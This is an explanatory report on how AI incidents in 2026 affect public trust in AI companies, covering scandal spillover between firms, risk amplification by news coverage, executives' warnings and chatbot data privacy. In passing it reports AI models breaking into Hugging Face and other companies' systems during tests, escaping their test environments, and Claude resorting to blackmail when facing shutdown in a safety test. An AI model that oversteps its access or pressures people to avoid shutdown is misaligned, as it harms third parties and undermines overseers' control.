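Longoni and colleagues attribute their results to people's well-known tendency to see members of other groups as more alike than members of their own. Participants in the unemployment study rated the algorithms doing this work as more similar to one another (5.60) than the people doing it (4.46). This difference in perceived similarity statistically accounted for 0.48 of the 0.67-point gap. The gap did not depend on participants' scores on a 16-question test of AI knowledge.

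Those ratings came after the main question, so people who had already decided that the second algorithm would fail might have called the two similar to be consistent. The next study tested this better by changing how similar people thought the algorithms were. Half the participants read that states hired different contractors to train their algorithms, so the algorithms had very little in common. Among them, the gap between algorithms and people shrank to 0.19 points and was no longer statistically significant. A general dislike of algorithms would not have disappeared so easily. But this was a strong intervention, since it came close to telling participants that the first algorithm's failure was irrelevant.

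Human involvement also removed the effect. In a study of 304 people, participants rated the expected likelihood of error at 5.39 for a second algorithm, but at 4.30 if the algorithm only made a first calculation and a person made the final decision, about the same as for a person working alone (4.60). Participants were in effect rating a person's decision, so the result does not show that light supervision of a mostly independent system would reassure anyone. AI agents, which work mostly independently, would presumably benefit little from such supervision.

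Among 400 participants, only those who scored above 3.17 on a five-point scale of discomfort with new technology generalized more from algorithmic failures than from human ones. The average score was 3.41.

More recent work also finds this effect but may point to a different explanation. *Once One Fails, All Are Suspect* (2026) reports four experiments in which people generalised AI errors more widely than comparable human errors, apparently because they thought AI was inflexible and unable to learn from its mistakes. Both explanations could be true, but they imply different remedies. A company should explain how its system differs from others if people think all AI systems are alike, and show that it has corrected the fault if they think AI can't learn.

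The effect also occurs when people use algorithms themselves rather than read fictional news stories. *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction* (2026) describes earlier research in which people worked with several algorithms on prediction tasks. After one performed badly, they were less willing to use unrelated ones.

People can also misjudge the system that failed. Raphael Raux and Bnaya Dreyfuss, whose work appears in Marginal Revolution's *How badly do humans misjudge AIs?*, found that people infer too much when an AI fails at a task humans find easy. An AI can fail at such a task and still perform well overall. Someone who overestimates one system's faults makes a second mistake by assuming that other systems share them.

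### From AI systems to companies

None of this shows that people lose trust in Google when OpenAI fails, since a company has managers, a history and a brand as well as a model. Longoni and colleagues began to test this with 299 people, who read that an algorithm, a person or a brand had miscalculated unemployment benefits. Participants rated the likelihood that another algorithm, person or brand would make the same mistake at 5.14 for algorithms, 4.46 for people and 4.21 for brands. They mostly attributed the brand's mistake to human decisions, which may be why they didn't generalize from it more than from a person's mistake.

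On this account, a failure should reduce trust in other AI companies more if the public blames the model than if it blames the managers. The break-ins by AI models would hurt the whole industry, while Google's seven weeks of silence would mainly hurt Google.

The Volkswagen emissions scandal is a problem for that prediction. In 2015 it emerged that the company had fitted diesel cars with software that cheated official emissions tests. This was deliberate, so Volkswagen should have taken nearly all the blame. Yet in *Firms and Collective Reputation*, Bachmann, Ehrlich and colleagues (2023) found substantial damage to the other German carmakers. Using a difference-in-differences comparison and a model of consumer demand, they estimated that the spillover lowered the value consumers put on these companies' vehicles by an average of $2,057 and reduced their annual sales by 34.6%.

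This is the best evidence that one company's dishonesty can hurt its competitors, because it concerns an actual scandal and actual purchases. German carmakers may be an unusual case, though. They had long benefited from a shared reputation for good engineering, so they had more to lose from one another's scandals than companies with little in common would. AI companies don't share a national reputation like that, but the public does group them under the label "AI".

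In *When Will a Brand Scandal Spillover and How Should Competitors Respond?*, Roehm and Tybout (2006) used three experiments to find out which scandals spread to competitors. According to Longoni and colleagues' summary, a scandal spreads if the company is typical of its category or if the problem concerns something typical of the category. For example, a scandal about Burger King's hamburger meat lowered opinions of Wendy's.

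OpenAI's breach meets both conditions because ChatGPT is by far the best-known chatbot and every leading developer tests what its own models can do. A controversy over one chief executive's politics would probably do less damage to other companies.

Suspicion of the other developers was also partly justified. Anyone who suspected in July that Google's models had broken into other companies would have been right, because Gemini had done so in May. Developers use similar training methods, and some hire the same outside testers. In the benefits experiments, people stopped generalising in the version where the AI systems came from unrelated contractors, but leading AI companies could not honestly claim to be so different from each other.

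Evidence from other industries is mixed. *Halo (Spillover) Effects in Social Media* examined online comments about 48 car models from four brands during a series of recalls. According to the American Marketing Association's digest *Brands May Suffer Impact from Rivals' Bad Press*, a significant share of the negative talk spread to competitors and could reduce their sales. But Mackalski and Belisle, in *Measuring the short-term spillover impact of a product recall on a brand*, found no damage to competing brands when Land O'Lakes recalled butter in 2003. The recall affected the company's other products and shops' own-label goods, but the effect soon faded. Shoppers may have seen the recall as one producer's mistake, unrelated to how other companies made their butter.

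### When a scandal helps competitors

A failure can make competitors look better by comparison, which psychologists call a contrast effect. When Toyota recalled cars, General Motors offered incentives to Toyota's customers. Fang, Astvansh and colleagues (2024) point out that a competitor's managers cannot be sure whether buyers will see their brand as better or equally suspect.

The 2015 *E. coli* outbreak at Chipotle, an American restaurant chain, helped some of its competitors. The outbreak was caused by Chipotle's own practices, which set it apart from the rest of the industry. The reputations of other Mexican restaurants near a Chipotle improved, but only while the outbreak was still on people's minds. A company's nationality can also determine who gains. American consumers who learned of a moral failure by a Japanese or German brand became less inclined to buy other brands from the same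 country and more inclined to buy American ones. By the same logic, a scandal at OpenAI might hurt Google and Anthropic in Europe while helping a European developer.

Such gains seem to be the exception. *The spillover effects of positive and negative buzz on brand attitudes* covered hundreds of American brands and found that bad publicity about one brand commonly harmed attitudes toward its competitors. It found no evidence of positive spillover.

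If a competitor gained users after a scandal, that would be poor evidence of a contrast effect. Someone who gives up ChatGPT but still needs a chatbot for work may switch to Claude while thinking less of the whole industry.

### Can an AI company escape by being different?

Most polls cover the AI industry as a whole, so they cannot show why one company's failure hurts the others. Euronews' *AI has failed to win people's trust. Its makers?* (2026) reported in August that people trusted the makers of AI even less than AI itself. In November, YouGov asked Americans to rate the leaders of major AI companies as a single group, so the results cannot show whether any one company has escaped the general distrust. YouGov also found that tobacco and gambling firms were far more unpopular in Britain than AI firms. Britons therefore do distinguish between industries they dislike, but it is unclear whether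 they distinguish between companies in the same industry.

Americans do seem to distinguish between AI companies to some extent, since trust in Gemini rose in Morning Consult's tracking while trust in xAI fell. But these ratings predate the Hugging Face breach, and differences in ordinary times do not show that a company would keep the public's trust when a competitor fails. Gemini may also benefit from the name and reach of Google, which people knew long before they had heard of chatbots.

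A company gains little from being different if few people know it. Most Americans had no opinion of Anthropic in the same tracking, and people who cannot tell it from OpenAI can judge it only by what they think of AI companies in general. Smaller developers are therefore probably the most exposed to spillover, however careful they are.

The difference between a company and its competitors must also be real. Anthropic has long presented itself as especially concerned with safety, but it could hardly have claimed to be an exception after its own models' break-ins. If a company advertises its caution, a later failure will look like a broken promise as well as a mistake.

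Denials carry a similar risk. If Google had responded to the breach in July by saying that its models never did such things, the news in September would have made it look dishonest or ignorant. A denial can also draw attention to a company that nobody had suspected. A denial makes the most sense when people already associate the company with the failure and the company can prove it was not involved.

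### Paying for other companies' carelessness

Because of spillover, a careless company pays only part of the cost of its failures, and its competitors pay some of the rest. As a hypothetical example, suppose there are five AI companies, and a failure at any one of them costs that company $100 million in lost business and each of the other four $40 million. A precaution that costs $30 million a year and lowers a company's annual risk of failure by 20 percentage points would save that company an average of $20 million a year, which is less than the precaution costs. But it would save the five companies a combined average of $52 million a year.

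The precaution is a bad investment for a company acting alone, because it costs $30 million a year and saves the company an average of $20 million (20% of $100 million). But it also saves each of the four competitors $8 million, so the industry as a whole saves $52 million by spending $30 million. If all five companies took the precaution, each would be $22 million a year better off. But each would do even better if only the other four took it, and if all five reason this way, none of them will take it.

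The problem would disappear if customers could tell the companies apart. If the company at fault bore the whole $260 million loss, the precaution would save it $52 million a year, so it would have good reason to pay for it. A contrast effect would strengthen this incentive by sending the careless company's customers to its competitors. The public's habit of seeing AI companies as alike therefore spreads blame unfairly and reduces the reward for being careful.

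Competition makes this worse. In the example, a failure leaves the company at fault only $60 million behind its competitors, because they lose money too. Managers who care mainly about staying ahead may think the risk is worth taking if skipping the precaution saves time. The calculation also leaves out harm to people and organizations outside the industry. Hugging Face suffered a break-in, and ChatGPT users had their images posted online, so a precaution could be worthwhile for society even if it costs the five companies more than it saves them.

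Spillover may also distort decisions about disclosure. If one company's admission harms them all, its competitors would prefer it to keep quiet, though there is no evidence that anyone pressured OpenAI or Google to do so. Once one company has admitted a failure, however, the public may already suspect the others, so admitting their own failures would hurt them less. This could partly explain why Anthropic and Meta came forward so soon after OpenAI, although they may simply have started looking for similar incidents.

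An AI company with excellent safeguards can still lose business because of a competitor's negligence, and improving its own safeguards further won't prevent that. This gives each company a selfish reason to care about its competitors' safety, and is partly why some industries set up bodies to police their own members.

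## How do news coverage and reports of lost control change opinion?

Hardly anyone sees an AI model break into a company's servers, so public opinion of the 2026 break-ins depends heavily on who reported them and how. The Hugging Face breach is not known to have injured anyone, but two days after OpenAI announced it, members of Congress proposed a law that would let the government shut down AI models.

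### From a small event to large effects

*The Social Amplification of Risk* (Kasperson, Renn and colleagues, 1988) tries to explain why events that experts consider minor can alarm the public and have serious consequences. One of its examples is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. The radiation released will probably never kill anyone, but the accident devastated the company that ran the plant, led to stricter regulation and increased opposition to nuclear power.

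The social amplification of risk framework begins with an event such as an accident or the discovery of pollution. People draw conclusions from the event, called signals, for example that a technology is more dangerous than they had thought. These signals reach the public through "amplification stations", which include scientists, journalists, campaign groups, public agencies, the organisation responsible for the hazard, and friends and colleagues. Each station selects some of the information, interprets it and passes on a changed version, so the danger may end up seeming larger or smaller than it did at first.

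People then act on what they have heard, which has secondary effects such as lost sales, new regulations, higher insurance costs or lower trust in institutions. These effects can set off further reactions far from the original event. In the 1980s, Switzerland recalled 200 tons of its Vacherin Mont d'Or cheese because of bacterial contamination. Rival French producers celebrated at first, but worldwide consumption of the cheese then fell by more than 25%, regardless of who had made it.

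Kasperson and colleagues expected a story to raise more concern if it received a lot of coverage, divided experts, was dramatic, or used language with strong associations, such as "mushroom clouds" in the case of nuclear energy. They thought even balanced coverage might raise concern, because they doubted that reassuring claims could cancel out frightening ones. The framework also covers attenuation, where people worry less than experts think they should. Their examples included smoking, radon gas in homes and driving without a seat belt.

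### The reaction to the July disclosure

People drew different conclusions from OpenAI's July 21 announcement. *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident Demands Urgent Congressional Oversight* (Branch, 2026) said the breach had "shattered the premise that existing safety practices are sufficient" to contain the most advanced AI systems. In a letter to OpenAI, House Homeland Security Committee Democrats (2026) worried that the company had apparently failed to notice and stop the attack as it happened, a doubt about its competence. By September, Republican senator Josh Hawley was also questioning its honesty, accusing OpenAI of withholding important details from its August technical report, according to CyberScoop.

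In 1988, Kasperson and colleagues listed events likely to send strong signals, and two closely resemble events in 2026. News that hazardous waste has spread beyond its storage site suggests that the managers are not in control, much as the news of models leaving their test environment did. An official's resignation on grounds of conscience suggests that the managers are hiding something, and many people may have understood Jacob Coxon's departure from Anthropic that way. The list also includes a regulator's assurance that a contaminant is less dangerous than other risks, which can suggest that the managers do not care about the people exposed to it. An AI company could give the same impression by emphasising how little damage a break-in did.

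A news story's wording and choice of details can also change opinion. Reuters' *White House monitors OpenAI's 'rogue' AI incident, lawmakers propose 'kill switch'* (2026) reported that an AI system had "gone rogue" during testing. The phrase suggests rebellion, although by OpenAI's account the models were apparently looking for the answers to a test. The story did not mention that OpenAI's staff had switched off the models' usual filters. Readers who knew that might have blamed the models less and the company more.

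Public Citizen's *Congressional Open Letter* (2026) linked the breach to years of earlier warnings and called for a congressional investigation. More than 1,100 employees of leading AI companies signed a separate letter asking the US government to support tools for "deliberately pacing" AI development.

Most of the visible secondary effects were political. The AI Kill Switch Act, proposed on July 23, would let the Department of Homeland Security intervene when a model takes a risky action that its developer did not intend. Six House members, from both parties, proposed mandatory security audits by independent firms. But according to Reuters, Senator Mark Warner had called for government testing of the most powerful models before OpenAI's announcement, and he then cited the breach as proof that he was right.

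The reaction grew again in September, when a Senate subcommittee led by Hawley opened an investigation into OpenAI's handling of the breach. His letter to the company, which Axios obtained, also cited warnings Anthropic researchers had made that week. A resignation at Anthropic had thus helped renew pressure on OpenAI over events in July. IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, still thought Congress was unlikely to pass an AI safety law before the November elections. National polls showed no large drop in AI use, so there was little sign of lost sales.

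### Why one warning reached 100 million views

Other researchers had left AI companies with public warnings before Coxon. When Jan Leike left OpenAI in May 2024, he wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products", and his post received 6.1 million views. Mrinank Sharma's resignation from Anthropic in February 2026 received about 1 million, and Coxon's received more than 100 million. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet*, argues that the public mood had changed much more than the warning itself. A majority had come to oppose data centres in February and March, so by September many people were ready to believe bad news about AI.

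Lichtenberg also suggests that Coxon's posts set off what Timur Kuran and Cass Sunstein call an availability cascade, in which a belief seems more plausible the more often people hear it. A cascade can spread a true warning as easily as a false one, so the number of views doesn't show whether Coxon was right.

The Hugging Face breach probably also contributed to the stronger reaction to Coxon. Her readers had recently learned that models from several companies had broken into real computer systems, while Leike's readers mostly had to take his word that safety was suffering. The difference in reaction may therefore partly have been a reasonable response to better evidence. But many people who saw the posts may not have believed them, since opinion of AI was no worse in late September than in March.

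### Is there a correct level of concern?

Critics have objected since 1988 that the word "amplification" implies a true level of risk, which the public then exaggerates. *Managing the social amplification of risk* (Busby and Onggo, 2012) points out that experts often disagree about a risk or turn out to be wrong, so there may be no agreed level to compare public concern with. Kasperson and colleagues had denied that risks divide into "true" and "distorted" ones. But they set out to explain why people worry about risks that experts consider minor, which treats the experts' view as the standard.

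The framework can be used to describe how concern spread, but not to determine whether people were overreacting. This is a serious limitation for AI, where experts disagree widely about the risk. Some, like Evan Hubinger of Anthropic, take the risk of extinction seriously, while others in the field regard such talk as hype. If Hubinger is right, the public response to the July breach was too mild.

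Busby and Onggo suggest treating amplification as an accusation that one group makes against another, based on ten focus groups and 13 interviews about diseases that pass from animals to humans, such as avian flu. Participants tended to keep their own view of the danger and find reasons why everyone else was exaggerating it or playing it down. Busby and Onggo had expected the public to use experts' statements to correct their first impressions, but found no evidence that they did. One group dismissed official reassurance about a 2007 outbreak as a conspiracy between industry and government.

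In Busby and Onggo's computer simulation, this kind of suspicion pushed the public and the authorities much further apart, and could leave people permanently more anxious after an outbreak ended. This result depends on the simulation's assumptions, but the focus groups make them fairly believable. If people respond to AI companies the same way, a reassuring statement from OpenAI may convince few people who did not already trust the company.

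The framework is also hard to test. Kasperson, Webler and colleagues (2022), in *The social amplification of risk framework*, accept that it is not a theory and report the criticism that it can only explain events after they have happened. Their review found that later researchers had put more effort into measuring media coverage than into working out how it influences people. A study for Britain's Health and Safety Executive (HSE, 2001) found that people combine the news with their own experience and knowledge. Heavy coverage of a breach is therefore weak evidence that the coverage changed anyone's mind.

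### Why lost control is frightening

A small accident in an unfamiliar system can cause more alarm than a deadly accident in a familiar one. In an example from Kasperson and colleagues, a train crash that kills many people may cause little disturbance beyond their families and friends, because everyone understands roughly how trains crash. A minor accident at a nuclear reactor, however, may suggest that nobody fully understands or controls the technology and that worse could follow.

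Psychologists have studied these reactions since the 1970s by asking people to rate hazards on scales, and *Mapping Public Perception of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) applies this approach to AI. Psychologists typically find that two groups of characteristics, dread and unfamiliarity, shape how risky a hazard seems. People dread a hazard more when they cannot control it, did not choose to face it and can imagine it causing a catastrophe. It seems more unfamiliar when it is new, hard to observe and puzzling even to scientists.

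A model that escapes its developer's control has all of these characteristics. A chatbot user who gets a wrong answer can check the next one or stop using the product, but nobody outside the company can do much about an agent that has reached the internet. Hugging Face never agreed to take part in OpenAI's test. Criminals who misuse a model are also frightening, but they are a more familiar threat because police and courts have long dealt with crime. After a model escapes control, people can also easily imagine a more capable one doing something similar with much worse results.

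This alarm can be rational. Railways have such long safety records that one more crash hardly changes anyone's estimate of the danger, but the first widely known break-in by an AI model is much stronger evidence about what future models might do.

Surveys suggest that people care about human control of AI, though perhaps no more than they care about jobs. Ortutay and Sanders (2026) report in *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* that about eight in ten Americans thought it extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, and about as many said the same of protecting workers. *Perception Gaps in Risk, Benefit, and Value Between Experts and Public* (2024) noted that most people worried more about practical problems such as losing their jobs than about threats to human existence. People now seem to find such threats more believable.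 In a Politico poll covered by Landymore (2026) in *The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI*, most Americans accepted that AI could destroy humanity, though people who believe this can still worry more about their wages.

None of these studies compared an escaped model with another kind of AI failure, such as a data leak or a dishonest statement. The claim that lost control does the most damage to trust is inferred from research on other hazards, and some of that research suggests otherwise. Busby and Onggo cite evidence that misconduct by the organisation involved is typically the largest influence on amplification. If so, the public may care more that OpenAI's staff let the test continue after an alert than that its models escaped.

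### An experiment on AI in government

The best experimental evidence on control comes from public services. In *Artificial Intelligence in Government*, Wuttke, Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2025) randomly varied parts of short descriptions to find out which parts affected people's answers, a method called a factorial survey experiment. They surveyed 1,198 people in the United Kingdom. Each person read one description of how their country might process tax returns, one about welfare applications and one about bail decisions.

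Every description came in five versions. In one, people did the work, with delays or inconsistent decisions. In another, an AI system made the process faster and more consistent. The other three described the same benefits, but each added a different structural risk: officials had come to depend on the AI, citizens could hardly challenge its decisions, or nobody could tell how it reached them.

After each description, participants rated their trust in government and their feeling of having lost control on seven-point scales. "Control" meant citizens' control over decisions that affect them, rather than a developer's control over its model. When people did the work, average trust was 3.21 and the average feeling of lost control was 4.14. The table shows how the AI versions changed these averages.

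| Version | Trust in government | Feeling of lost control |
|---|---|---|
| AI with benefits only | +0.51 | +0.36 |
| Benefits and dependence on AI | −0.51 | +1.29 |
| Benefits and decisions that are hard to challenge | −0.45 | +1.22 |
| Benefits and decisions that nobody can explain | −0.55 | +1.29 |

Even the wholly favourable version made people feel less in control, although it raised their trust. People can apparently welcome a faster service and still feel that they are losing control over decisions. After reading about dependence on AI, 81.6% scored above the midpoint of the scale for lost control, compared with 45.4% of those who read about human officials. Between 66% and 71% of those who read about any of the risks wanted the government to use less AI.

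The table understates the effect of mentioning a risk because Wuttke and colleagues compared every version with the one in which people did the work. The three risk versions also described the benefits, so it is fairer to compare them with the benefits-only version. In that comparison, adding a risk lowered trust by about one point and raised the feeling of lost control by about 0.9.

But the added paragraphs were alarming, and a calmer account of the same risks might have had a smaller effect. In the tax example, the AI had already made systematic errors that the remaining staff could not trace, and another version described "a dehumanised bureaucratic apparatus". The results for trust also varied by service. For welfare, neither dependence on AI nor the difficulty of challenging decisions lowered trust significantly compared with human officials, perhaps because participants had read that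 the human system left applicants waiting for weeks.

It is also unclear which government participants were rating. The trust questions asked about the government "in this country", but participants had just imagined a country with a different tax or welfare system and may have rated its government instead. Wuttke and colleagues recruited participants through Prolific and matched the sample to the UK population by age, sex and political affiliation, but it was not a random sample.

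In the version most relevant to AI companies, nobody could explain the decisions because the developer refused to reveal how it had trained its system. Trust in the government fell even though it was the developer that withheld the information. Wuttke and colleagues did not ask about trust in the developer, which might well have fallen further.

### The missing experiment on news coverage

Researchers do not appear to have shown people real news reports of an AI incident and then measured their trust in the company responsible. Longoni and colleagues came close in their experiments on benefit errors, but they mostly asked participants about other algorithms rather than the organisation responsible. *Media amplification, model source cues, and expectancy violation* describes an experiment on media amplification and people's acceptance of AI for health advice, but accepting a chatbot's advice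 is different from trusting its maker after a break-in.

News coverage can change how people understand an incident. In one safety test, Anthropic's Claude model resorted to blackmail when it faced being shut down. Andrew Ng, the founder of the education company DeepLearning.AI, complains in *Why People Don’t Trust AI and What To Do About It* that news reports led many people to think the behaviour had arisen naturally, when skilled researchers had worked hard to provoke it. An experiment could test whether such coverage affects trust in Anthropic by giving some people the full story and others a version that leaves out the provocation.

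There is evidence from real news coverage of genetically modified food. *Why Do Countries Regulate Environmental Health Risks Differently?* describes a study by Frewer, Miles and Marsh of a period when worrying but unpublished research led to heavy coverage. The public came to see the food as riskier and less beneficial. The perceived risk fell again as coverage declined, but the perceived benefits stayed low for at least a year.

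If AI news affects opinion the same way, a poll that measures only perceived danger could show a full recovery while people still expect less benefit from the technology. But the food study tracked opinion over time without a comparison group that missed the news, so other events may have contributed to the changes.

### Do executives' warnings create the distrust?

AI executives are a major source of frightening news about AI. In Axios' *AI CEOs are scaring America* (2026), David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, complained that they were "scaring the bejeezus out of the public". Ng blames leading AI companies for comparing their technology to nuclear weapons to make it seem extraordinarily powerful. OpenAI's head of global affairs, Chris Lehane, said in April that some talk about AI was not responsible and that such ideas "do have consequences". According to Fortune (2026), he spoke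 shortly after a man allegedly threw a Molotov cocktail at the gate of Sam Altman's home.

Some critics doubt that the warnings are sincere. Serazio (2026), in *AI might “kill us all.” That’s still a savvy sales pitch*, argues that talk of extinction also advertises how powerful the technology is. Axios argues that the warnings also help companies raise money, because a dangerous technology seems to need a few responsible companies to build it. Lennard (2026), in *Tech CEOs’ Doomsaying Is a Distraction from Real, Existing Harms of AI*, objects that the warnings draw attention away from data centres and military uses of AI.

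A warning can be true even if a company profits from it. AI researchers had discussed the fear of extinction for years, so the industry's salespeople did not invent it. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the field, left Google in 2023 so that he could speak freely about the danger. A warning is more convincing when the speaker gives something up, as Hinton and Coxon did by resigning. By that standard, Anthropic's decision in November to delay training its next model should be more convincing than its chief executive's essays.

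That chief executive, Dario Amodei, denies that he caused the gloom. Ma (2026) reports in *Dario Amodei admits AI suffers from a crisis of trust* that he thinks ordinary people have distrusted companies and governments for decades. He also argues that honesty about risks is no worse for public trust than ignoring them, and may be better. Amodei has an obvious interest in this conclusion, but surveys support part of his argument by showing that Americans distrusted large technology companies before the failures of 2026.

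The executives' forecasts about jobs have probably damaged trust more than their talk of extinction. Fear for jobs fits the decline in trust up to May better than most other explanations. Amodei predicted that AI could eliminate half of white-collar jobs, though he has since softened the warning. CTV News reports that Altman and Nvidia's Jensen Huang now argue that such predictions were overblown or, in some cases, disingenuous. Ma notes that OpenAI and Anthropic changed their message while preparing to sell shares to the public. Anyone who believed the original forecasts now has reason to wonder which message was honest.

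The case for warning the public about a danger depends on whether a serious failure follows. Suppose a warning immediately lowers trust in a company by 5 points. A later failure lowers it by another 10 points if the company gave the warning, or by 25 if it kept quiet. These numbers are invented, but they illustrate what the two sides disagree about. If the chance of failure is 20%, the company loses an average of 7 points by warning and 5 by keeping quiet. If the chance is 60%, it loses an average of 11 by warning and 15 by keeping quiet. The average losses are equal when the chance is one in three.

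Wuttke and colleagues found that describing a risk lowered trust even alongside a list of benefits, which suggests that a company loses some trust immediately when it warns the public. White and Eiser's experiments make it plausible that staying silent also lowers trust later, because people judged managers most harshly for missing a danger and hiding it. Neither study measured what happens to an AI company that warns the public and then fails. Some people may forgive the company for its candour, while others may ask why it went ahead.

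Models from four developers carried out break-ins in a single year, so the chance of another publicised failure is probably well above one in three. That is a reason for a company to warn the public. Its competitors may still object, because one company's warning can harm the others, just as its failure can.

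## What do people fear will happen to their data?

Most people only read about break-ins by AI models, but many have typed medical questions, work documents or half-finished ideas into a chatbot themselves. In June 2026 Britain's statistics office, the ONS, asked adults how AI could negatively affect their lives. The second most common answer, at 77%, was the use of their personal data without consent. Difficulty in recognising fake news came first (81%) and a greater chance of cybercrime third (63%).

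### Surveys about personal data

The ONS figure appears to be a share of all adults in Great Britain, not just of AI users or people who were already worried. The survey had 3,510 respondents, and the ONS weighted their answers to match the population. But respondents could select several answers, and it is easier to tick a worry than to think of it unprompted. They were also describing what AI might do, although the ONS's summary refers to "reported negative impacts", which a reader could mistake for harm that people had already suffered.

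The survey's definition of AI included voice assistants, product recommendations and facial recognition, so someone worried about a supermarket could give the same answer as someone worried about OpenAI. A third of adults had not knowingly used AI in the previous year. At least 10% of all adults must therefore belong to this group and still fear for their data. They may be thinking of photographs and posts that a company could collect without asking.

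EY's *UK embraces AI at scale* (2026) reports that, of 1,000 British consumers surveyed, 43% trusted companies to manage AI-related data effectively and 41% trusted governments to do so. The question does not distinguish between fear of a leak and fear that the company will misuse the data. Leaks are a common worry, since 73% were concerned about someone hacking or breaching AI systems. EY also found that scepticism was often highest among the people who used AI most, particularly educated office workers. As a consulting firm, EY has a commercial interest in finding that companies need better governance.

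Internationally, trust in companies' handling of data has hardly changed. In the Ipsos surveys that Stanford HAI reproduces, the share of people who trusted that companies using AI would protect their personal data was 50% in 2023, 47% in 2024 and 48% in 2025. All these surveys, including the ONS's, took place before September 2026, when scientists publicly questioned what OpenAI and Anthropic had done with the scientists' own unpublished work. The surveys therefore cannot show whether those disputes increased a fear that was already widespread.

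### Contextual integrity

More people in the ONS survey worried about the use of their data without consent than about crime. The philosopher Helen Nissenbaum's theory of contextual integrity helps explain why people object even when nobody has stolen anything. She argues that privacy depends on whether information moves in ways that fit the setting in which people shared it, rather than on secrecy or even control over information.

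Nissenbaum describes a flow of information by its subject, sender, recipient, type and the conditions under which it is shared. If a patient tells a doctor about their depression in confidence, the doctor may tell a specialist. But if the doctor tells the patient's employer, the same information has gone to the wrong recipient, and the patient has good reason to feel betrayed. Objections of this kind were part of the reason several programmes for sharing health data failed.

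Under the theory, a new use of data that breaks existing norms can be defensible if it serves the purposes of the setting better, as some medical research does. But a clause in the terms of service is a weak defence, because few people read the terms and most base their expectations on the setting.

Chatbots are so new that people have not settled what to expect from them. A scientist who puts a draft into an AI tool may think of the tool as a notebook, while the company's terms may allow it to use the draft to improve its products. Contextual integrity, which judges a use of data by the norms of the setting where the data was shared, explains why the two sides clash, but it gives little help in deciding who is right when those norms are not yet established.

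De-identification, which removes details that link data to a person, may not satisfy everyone. It can protect a patient, because the harm comes mainly from someone learning whose illness it is. But a mathematician's unpublished idea is just as useful to a competitor without the mathematician's name on it. Removing the name could make matters worse, since nobody would then know whom to credit.

### Keeping, training, reading and exposing

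An AI company can keep a conversation, train a model on it, let staff read it or expose it to outsiders. It may do any of these without the others, though people often treat them as one thing. A promise not to train on chats, for example, does not mean that nobody will read them.

Keeping a conversation makes the other harms people fear possible. In May 2025, a US court ordered OpenAI to preserve ChatGPT conversations, including ones that users had deleted, as possible evidence in a copyright case brought by *The New York Times* and other publishers. OpenAI opposed the order, which stopped applying to new conversations that September. The company then returned to its standard policy of removing deleted chats within 30 days, unless it has a legal or security reason to keep them. Under the consumer terms it introduced in 2025, Anthropic keeps chats for up to five years if users allow training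 on them, and normally for 30 days if not.

Training uses text to adjust the numbers inside a model. A model trained on a conversation may learn a method from it or occasionally repeat a passage, but it does not store the conversation as a file. Until 2025, Anthropic did not train on consumers' chats by default. That year it asked users to decide, with the permission preset to "on". OpenAI trains on consumers' ChatGPT conversations unless they opt out. Neither company trains on business customers' data by default.

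These policies leave a good deal unexplained. Willison (2026), a software developer, asks in *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* what a company means when it uses data to "improve model performance". It could train on the full text of a chat, use only the user's rating of an answer, or notice that its model handles a certain kind of problem badly and pay experts to write new examples. A user's idea could easily enter a model through the full text, but hardly at all through a rating. Willison asked someone at OpenAI whether a password-like key that a user accidentally gave to its coding tool could appear in another user's answer. The person assured him that the company took great care to prevent this but would not describe how.

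Staff may read chats to enforce the company's rules. Anthropic's policy lets authorised staff do this, and OpenAI announced in 2025 that a small team reviews chats in which users appear to be planning to hurt others, and may contact the police. In one case from Anthropic's September misuse report, covered in Fox Business' *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to use AI for biological weapons*, a user linked to Iran had Claude analyse public data to recommend targets among US naval forces. Anthropic banned the account and shared intelligence with governments. To catch such a user, a company has to examine what people do with its product, through software, staff or both, so people who want AI companies to stop criminals can hardly expect that nobody will ever look at a chat.

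AI companies can expose data by accident. In the summer of 2025, thousands of ChatGPT conversations appeared in Google's search results. Users had shared them by link and made them discoverable, often without understanding the option, which OpenAI then removed. A year later, OpenAI's agents posted ChatGPT users' images online. Fortune (2026) found close to 3,000 unpublished files linked to Anthropic's blog in a publicly searchable store, which Anthropic blamed on "human error". The files were the company's own material, not users' chats, but a similar mistake could expose other stores.

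Courts can also order AI companies to disclose users' data. In January 2026, a federal judge upheld an order that OpenAI hand over 20 million de-identified ChatGPT conversations to the publishers suing it. OpenAI had argued that this would invade users' privacy. Its privacy policy allows it to disclose data when the law requires, and although it can fight such an order in court, it can't promise users that it will win.

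### Tristan Buckmaster and OpenAI

On September 8, 2026, OpenAI announced that its AI agents had solved the Navier–Stokes problem, one of seven math problems that each carry a $1 million prize. The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids move, and the problem asks whether a fluid that starts moving smoothly can "blow up", meaning its speed becomes infinite in a finite time. The agents proved that it can, if a smooth outside force acts on the fluid.

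Tristan Buckmaster, a mathematician at New York University, had been working on closely related questions for about a year with Levent Alpöge, who works at Anthropic. Their collaboration was private, and neither employer was officially involved. They used several AI models and put all their drafts into Codex, OpenAI's coding tool. On August 15 they proved a similar result for the Euler equations, which leave out the fluid's viscosity. Their proof also relied on a smooth outside force, an approach they took from published work by the mathematicians Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa.

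Buckmaster spoke to OpenAI staff on September 6 and was alarmed to hear that their proof used an outside force too. He knew of almost nobody else working on that approach, and he did not think a model would arrive at it within days from the problem statement alone. He asked whether the model had trained on his Codex sessions or had access to them. According to his statement, quoted in Smithsonian Magazine's *A.I. May Have Solved a Longstanding Math Problem With a Million-Dollar Prize*, OpenAI replied that the model did not look up user data. He asked again about training and "did not get an answer". Scientific American names the person he asked as Bubeck, an OpenAI researcher.

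Buckmaster wrote that he did not know whether OpenAI had used his work, and added, "I am not accusing anyone of anything." He complained more firmly about how OpenAI had described its effort and proposed to share the credit, including its suggestion that he write a paper on OpenAI's result without Alpöge. Some coverage went further than he had. In one version of its headline, *OpenAI solution for the Navier-Stokes problem overshadowed by plagiarism controversy* (Ferreira, 2026) had Buckmaster saying that OpenAI "scraped" his Codex session.

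OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) denied that its researchers or agents had seen any of the pair's work before it became public, and said that "no specific user data was accessed in order to solve this problem". But it said it could not rule out that de-identified data from the two men's use of its products had helped improve its models, though it considered this unlikely.

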